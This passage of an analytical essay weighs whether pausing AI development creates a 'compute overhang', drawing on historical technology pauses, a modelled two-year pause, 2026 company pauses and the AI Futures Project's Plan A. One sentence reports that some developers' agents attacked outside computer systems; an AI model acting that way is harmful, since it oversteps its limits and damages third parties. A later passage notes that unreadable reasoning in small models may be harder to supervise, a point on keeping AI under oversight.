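A year after Altman's essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (2024) pointed out that this would enlarge the overhang he had claimed to worry about. It said he was unlikely to raise anything like $7 trillion, but that even 1% of that sum would nearly double a year's spending on chip-making equipment. Its author later commented that the article had aged well, because OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise call the overhang argument an excuse that Altman's rush for hardware showed to be hollow.

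A defender of Altman could reply that developers put new AI chips to use immediately. They use each batch to train a slightly better model and learn from it before the next batch arrives, so no idle stock builds up. This reasonably answers the worry that training runs will suddenly become much larger. It doesn't address how many copies of a new model could run, since developers can switch chips already in use to that model.

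The overhang argument is a reason to use existing chips more fully, but not a reason to build more. OpenAI's spending is therefore good evidence that the argument didn't guide the company's decisions, though it doesn't show whether the argument is correct.

### What happened when other technologies paused

If a pause usually ends in a burst of catching up, history should contain examples. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The graphs came from AI Impacts' own 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries on costs and production. A good example would show a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because some important input had kept improving.

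The closest example was the land speed record, which rose little between 1939 and 1963 and then shot up within two years. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. The record didn't quite return to its old trend, and it soon stalled again. Setting land speed records was also a minor pursuit, and if more money had been at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car years earlier.

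The capacity of optical cables did return to its trend after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable had needed one major change, and the delayed generation needed three at once. Progress in particle accelerators likewise slowed whenever a design neared its limits and sped up when physicists invented a new one. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops a technology that could have kept improving.

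Prohibition is closer to an AI pause, because the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and fully reversed the ban in 1933, and manufacturing methods improved in the meantime. Heninger couldn't find usable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. He also considered nuclear power, where stricter safety rules reversed a steady fall in building costs. Advocates of looser rules hope to return to the costs of the 1960s, about a tenth of today's. They don't expect costs to drop immediately to the much lower level they would have reached by now if the 1960s trend had continued.

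Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. For example, scientists agreed to a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and the guidelines that followed have kept the field more tightly regulated than it was before the ban. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field they can't rely on, and workers take longer to return than investors do. A pause also reduces demand for the technology's inputs. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than leap forward, though he still considers an overhang plausible enough to worry about.

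In a comment at AI Impacts, a reader objected that the bottleneck for most technologies is research into the technology itself, whereas for AI it may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. The point about the bottleneck is strong, since few technologies improve so reliably when people add more of one input. But it is doubtful that compute would keep getting cheaper regardless of a pause, because AI is a very large part of the market for AI chips. Jet engines kept improving while the land speed record stood still because record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for them.

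In the discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, another reader proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as an example. The treaties limited battleships until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By the reader's count, America's aircraft carrier strength then grew about eightfold during World War II. Heninger looked into the case and found that the available data on navies were off by a factor of ten in places. He also thought that a navy's size mostly reflects how threatened the country feels, and he did not change his conclusion.

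His search is moderate evidence against assuming that an overhang will follow a pause. The evidence would be stronger if he had found many pauses with outside causes and no catching up afterward. But he found few pauses with outside causes, and none in a technology as valuable as AI.

### A two-year pause in three versions

The effect of a pause on takeoff speed depends on what the pause stops. Suppose a developer is ready to train the first AGI at the start of 2027, when a two-year worldwide pause begins. The world had 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and at 2.6-fold growth a year it would have about 40 million when the pause begins. If each copy of the AGI needs 100 chips to work at human speed, those chips could run 400,000 copies. If research continues during the pause and software keeps improving threefold a year, each copy would need only about 11 chips by the end of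 it.

| What stops for two years | Chips when the pause ends | Copies they could run | A one-year takeoff now lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 270 million | 24 million | About 7 weeks |
| Training and chip production | 40 million | 3.6 million | About 6 months |
| Training, chip production and research | 40 million | 400,000 | 1 year |

The last column is a rough estimate that combines the AI Futures Project's rule for extra compute with Davidson and Houlden's formula, in which nine times as many copies make research about 1.9 times as fast.

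In the top row, chip sales keep growing as fast as they do now. If factories instead sold the same number of chips each year as in 2026, the stock would reach about 90 million, enough for 8 million copies, and takeoff would last between three and four months. The overhang therefore depends heavily on whether investors keep raising their spending during the pause.

Even a pause that stops only training wouldn't leave the world with more copies of the AGI in 2029 than it would have had without one. Without a pause, the world could run 400,000 copies in 2027, 3 million in 2028 and 24 million in 2029, even if the AGI did nothing to speed up progress. The pause removes the two years of gradual growth before 2029.

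A pause could also cause a jump in ability. With nearly seven times as many chips and software nine times as good, a developer could start its first training run after the pause with about 60 times the effective compute of the run it had planned. On Davidson's best guess, that is nearly half the distance, in orders of magnitude, from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AGI. The first new model might then be well beyond AGI. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring developers to increase training compute in small steps after the pause.

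### Whether algorithms would improve during the pause

Software would probably improve more slowly than the threefold yearly rate if the world stopped making chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute. The length of task that AI can complete and the compute behind it both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under their model, these steady rates imply that growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute, so AI would stop improving if compute stopped growing.

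Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows. In this scenario, the model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. They call the scenario mainly illustrative, and their experimental evidence for the model is limited. Because compute and task length both grew steadily, we can't tell from the historical data whether compute drove algorithmic progress or merely grew alongside it. The model also assumes there is no software-driven intelligence explosion, so we can't use it to predict whether one would follow a pause.

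If they are right, stopping chip production would leave little software progress to catch up on, and the 3.6 million copies in the table would fall towards 400,000. Banning only large training runs could have the opposite effect, because it would free many chips for small experiments and could speed up research for a time. How useful those experiments would be depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones.

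### Whether the time gained is worth the speed lost

In the example, all three versions of the pause give people more total time. Without a pause, takeoff would end after 12 months. With one, it ends after about 26 months if only training stops, 30 if chip production stops too, and 36 if everything stops. A pause can shorten takeoff by at most its original length. When only training stops, people lose about ten months of takeoff but gain 24 months before it. Building early would then be better only if a month during takeoff were worth more than about 2.3 months before it.

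Time during takeoff might be more useful than time before it. During takeoff, safety researchers could run experiments on very powerful systems and use each generation of AI to help check the next. Legislators also tend to respond to problems they can see. For regulating chatbots, ten years of preparation in 1990 would have been much less useful than one year after people had started using them.

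Yudkowsky and Soares reject this. They argue that nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that growing more capable AIs as soon as possible doesn't bring anyone closer. The work has many steps, each depending on the last, so it takes calendar time. If they are right, the extra 24 months are worth at least as much as the lost ten.

A two-year pause teaches researchers much more if it begins when the most capable AI is just short of AGI than if it begins ten years earlier. They can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and so get much of the benefit that the argument attributes to a slow takeoff. But nobody knows how close AGI is, so a government that waits for the best moment to pause may miss it.

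Altman's other reason for hurrying was that shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination". A few companies led the field in 2023, and they needed so much hardware that it was hard for anyone to join them unnoticed. This argument has become less convincing now that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones. Coordination also matters to a pause, because if only the most careful developers stop, the others will continue with the same growing supply of chips.

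### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers have tried brief pauses after some of their agents attacked outside computer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models.

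The companies kept selling existing models despite these pauses, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. Chip production also continued. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents of computing power between July and September, twice as much as in the previous three months. Customers had presumably ordered those chips long before the pauses, so the increase doesn't show how chip makers would respond to a long pause.

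The pauses were too short to create much of an overhang, because the world's AI compute, growing 2.6-fold a year, rises by less than 4% in two weeks. But the pauses show that the easiest kind for a company to carry out also lets chips accumulate. A developer can halt its own training overnight, but it has no power over factories in other countries, and it has good commercial reasons to keep taking deliveries.

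### Plan A and its growing stock of chips

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer slowdown. In its scenario *AI 2040*, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and recommends it. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group is "not exactly de-growthers," and chip production continues under the plan because the group wants the economic benefits of AI as well as safety.

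As Forethought describes the plan, the two countries pause software progress from about 2030 while the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own rule, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033 and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

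Unused software would accumulate too. Companies could still research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could immediately adopt all the forbidden algorithms.

To remedy this, the AI Futures Project proposes letting each side destroy the computing power that the other has added since the deal, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, for example, and China would build its own in Canada, so that neither would have to bomb the other's territory. Rivals could also hold switches that disable each other's chips. The plan relies on about 99% of the compute that matters for AI being in large data centres that governments can declare and inspect.

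At first, this system does not cover home computers and phones. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that, at current growth rates, their production would take until the mid-2030s to reach about twice today's level. If it seemed likely to reach that level, governments might have to limit it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

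Forethought doubts that the threat of destruction would work. Inspectors might need days to notice a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. Even if China immediately caught the United States cheating, it would have to decide to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the United States could quickly rebuild. If China hesitated for a few days, it might lose its chance, and the Americans could already have copied their improved AI to another location.

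How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly be fatal, a later, faster one couldn't be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion in 2030, Plan A could enable a fast takeoff that would otherwise never have happened.

Forethought's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. In the two-year example, stopping chip production while research continued left the world able to run 3.6 million copies instead of 24 million. But this approach has considerable disadvantages. Software is easier than hardware to steal for a secret project. With few chips, developers would also have more reason to use small models that reason in a form people can't read, which may be harder to supervise than large models that reason in readable text. Forethought calls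 this "a big deal" and isn't sure which approach is safer.

It leans towards limiting chips first because that decision is easier to reverse. If governments later find that they need more compute to make AI safe, they can build it, though this will take time. If they first build 100 times as much and then find that they can't enforce the deal, they will have to persuade the owners of extremely valuable data centres and factories to give them up.
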